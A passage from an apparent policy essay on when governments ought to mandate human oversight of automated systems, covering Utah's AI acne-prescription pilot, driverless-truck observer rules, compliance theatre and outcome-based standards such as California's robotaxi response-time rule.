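**Prescriptions in Utah.** A rule can also reduce review as evidence accumulates. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a state-approved trial in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

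If the first 100 prescriptions contained no serious errors, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 3 percent. After 500 without one, the upper limit would be 0.6 percent. That may be enough for a short list of treatments applied to the skin, but a drug that could kill someone would need a much longer trial. These limits are also unreliable unless the physicians would notice an error.

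### When a mandate is worth its cost

A mandate is most useful when other people bear most of the loss and can't easily make the firm pay. In the $6 example, requiring the firm to keep the people in place would cost it 80 cents per unit and save everyone else $3.60. It is also easier for an inspector to check whether a truck has a person in it than for a court to work out who caused a crash.

Rare emergencies strengthen the argument for a minimum standard, because a firm's own records may contain too few of them to estimate how often they happen. Gan and Gan point out that the standard doesn't require such an estimate. It ensures that some capacity exists whenever an emergency comes.

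The main objection to a mandate is that it can keep safer trucks off the road. Fong puts deaths in US truck crashes at more than 5,000 a year. If driverless trucks could take over a tenth of truck traffic and halve the deaths in that traffic, each year of delay would mean about 250 more deaths. Nobody has yet shown that driverless trucks are that much safer, and they have driven too few miles to tell. But a law that adds $1.03 per mile for an observer would make that evidence harder to collect, because few carriers would pay for the extra miles.

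A mandate can also produce token oversight. Darapaneni and colleagues call rules "compliance theatre" when audits succeed while the harm continues. A law that only requires a certain number of reviewers gives a firm no reason to find out whether they catch anything. The firm can hire the cheapest people who qualify, give them too much to read and still comply.

Another problem with fixed ratios is that they don't change with the technology. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* calls the one-to-three ratio arbitrary. The state's experience lends some support to this view, since lawmakers changed the number once and then abandoned it within about three months.

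Rules that set required results avoid some of these problems. Since July 2026, California has required robotaxi companies to answer emergency responders' calls within 30 seconds. A company can meet that standard with more staff, better software or fewer stalled cars, and a city can test it by calling. An equivalent rule for office work would require companies to catch a minimum share of planted errors.

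Such a standard still needs enforcement. Gan and Gan model an organization that bears 30 percent of the harm and must catch at least half of errors during outages. This requirement raises its costs six times as much with the strongest checker as with the weakest, so the firms with the best machines have the most to gain from evading it. An inspector should test these firms' staff with the machine switched off.

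Even a well-designed standard can be impossible to meet in some places. The original California bill required a technician to reach an incident within ten minutes. The industry pointed out that one stretch of highway in the state has more than 60 miles between exits. The June version left the time limit to the Department of Motor Vehicles, and the July version called for guidelines from the department on "reasonable response times."
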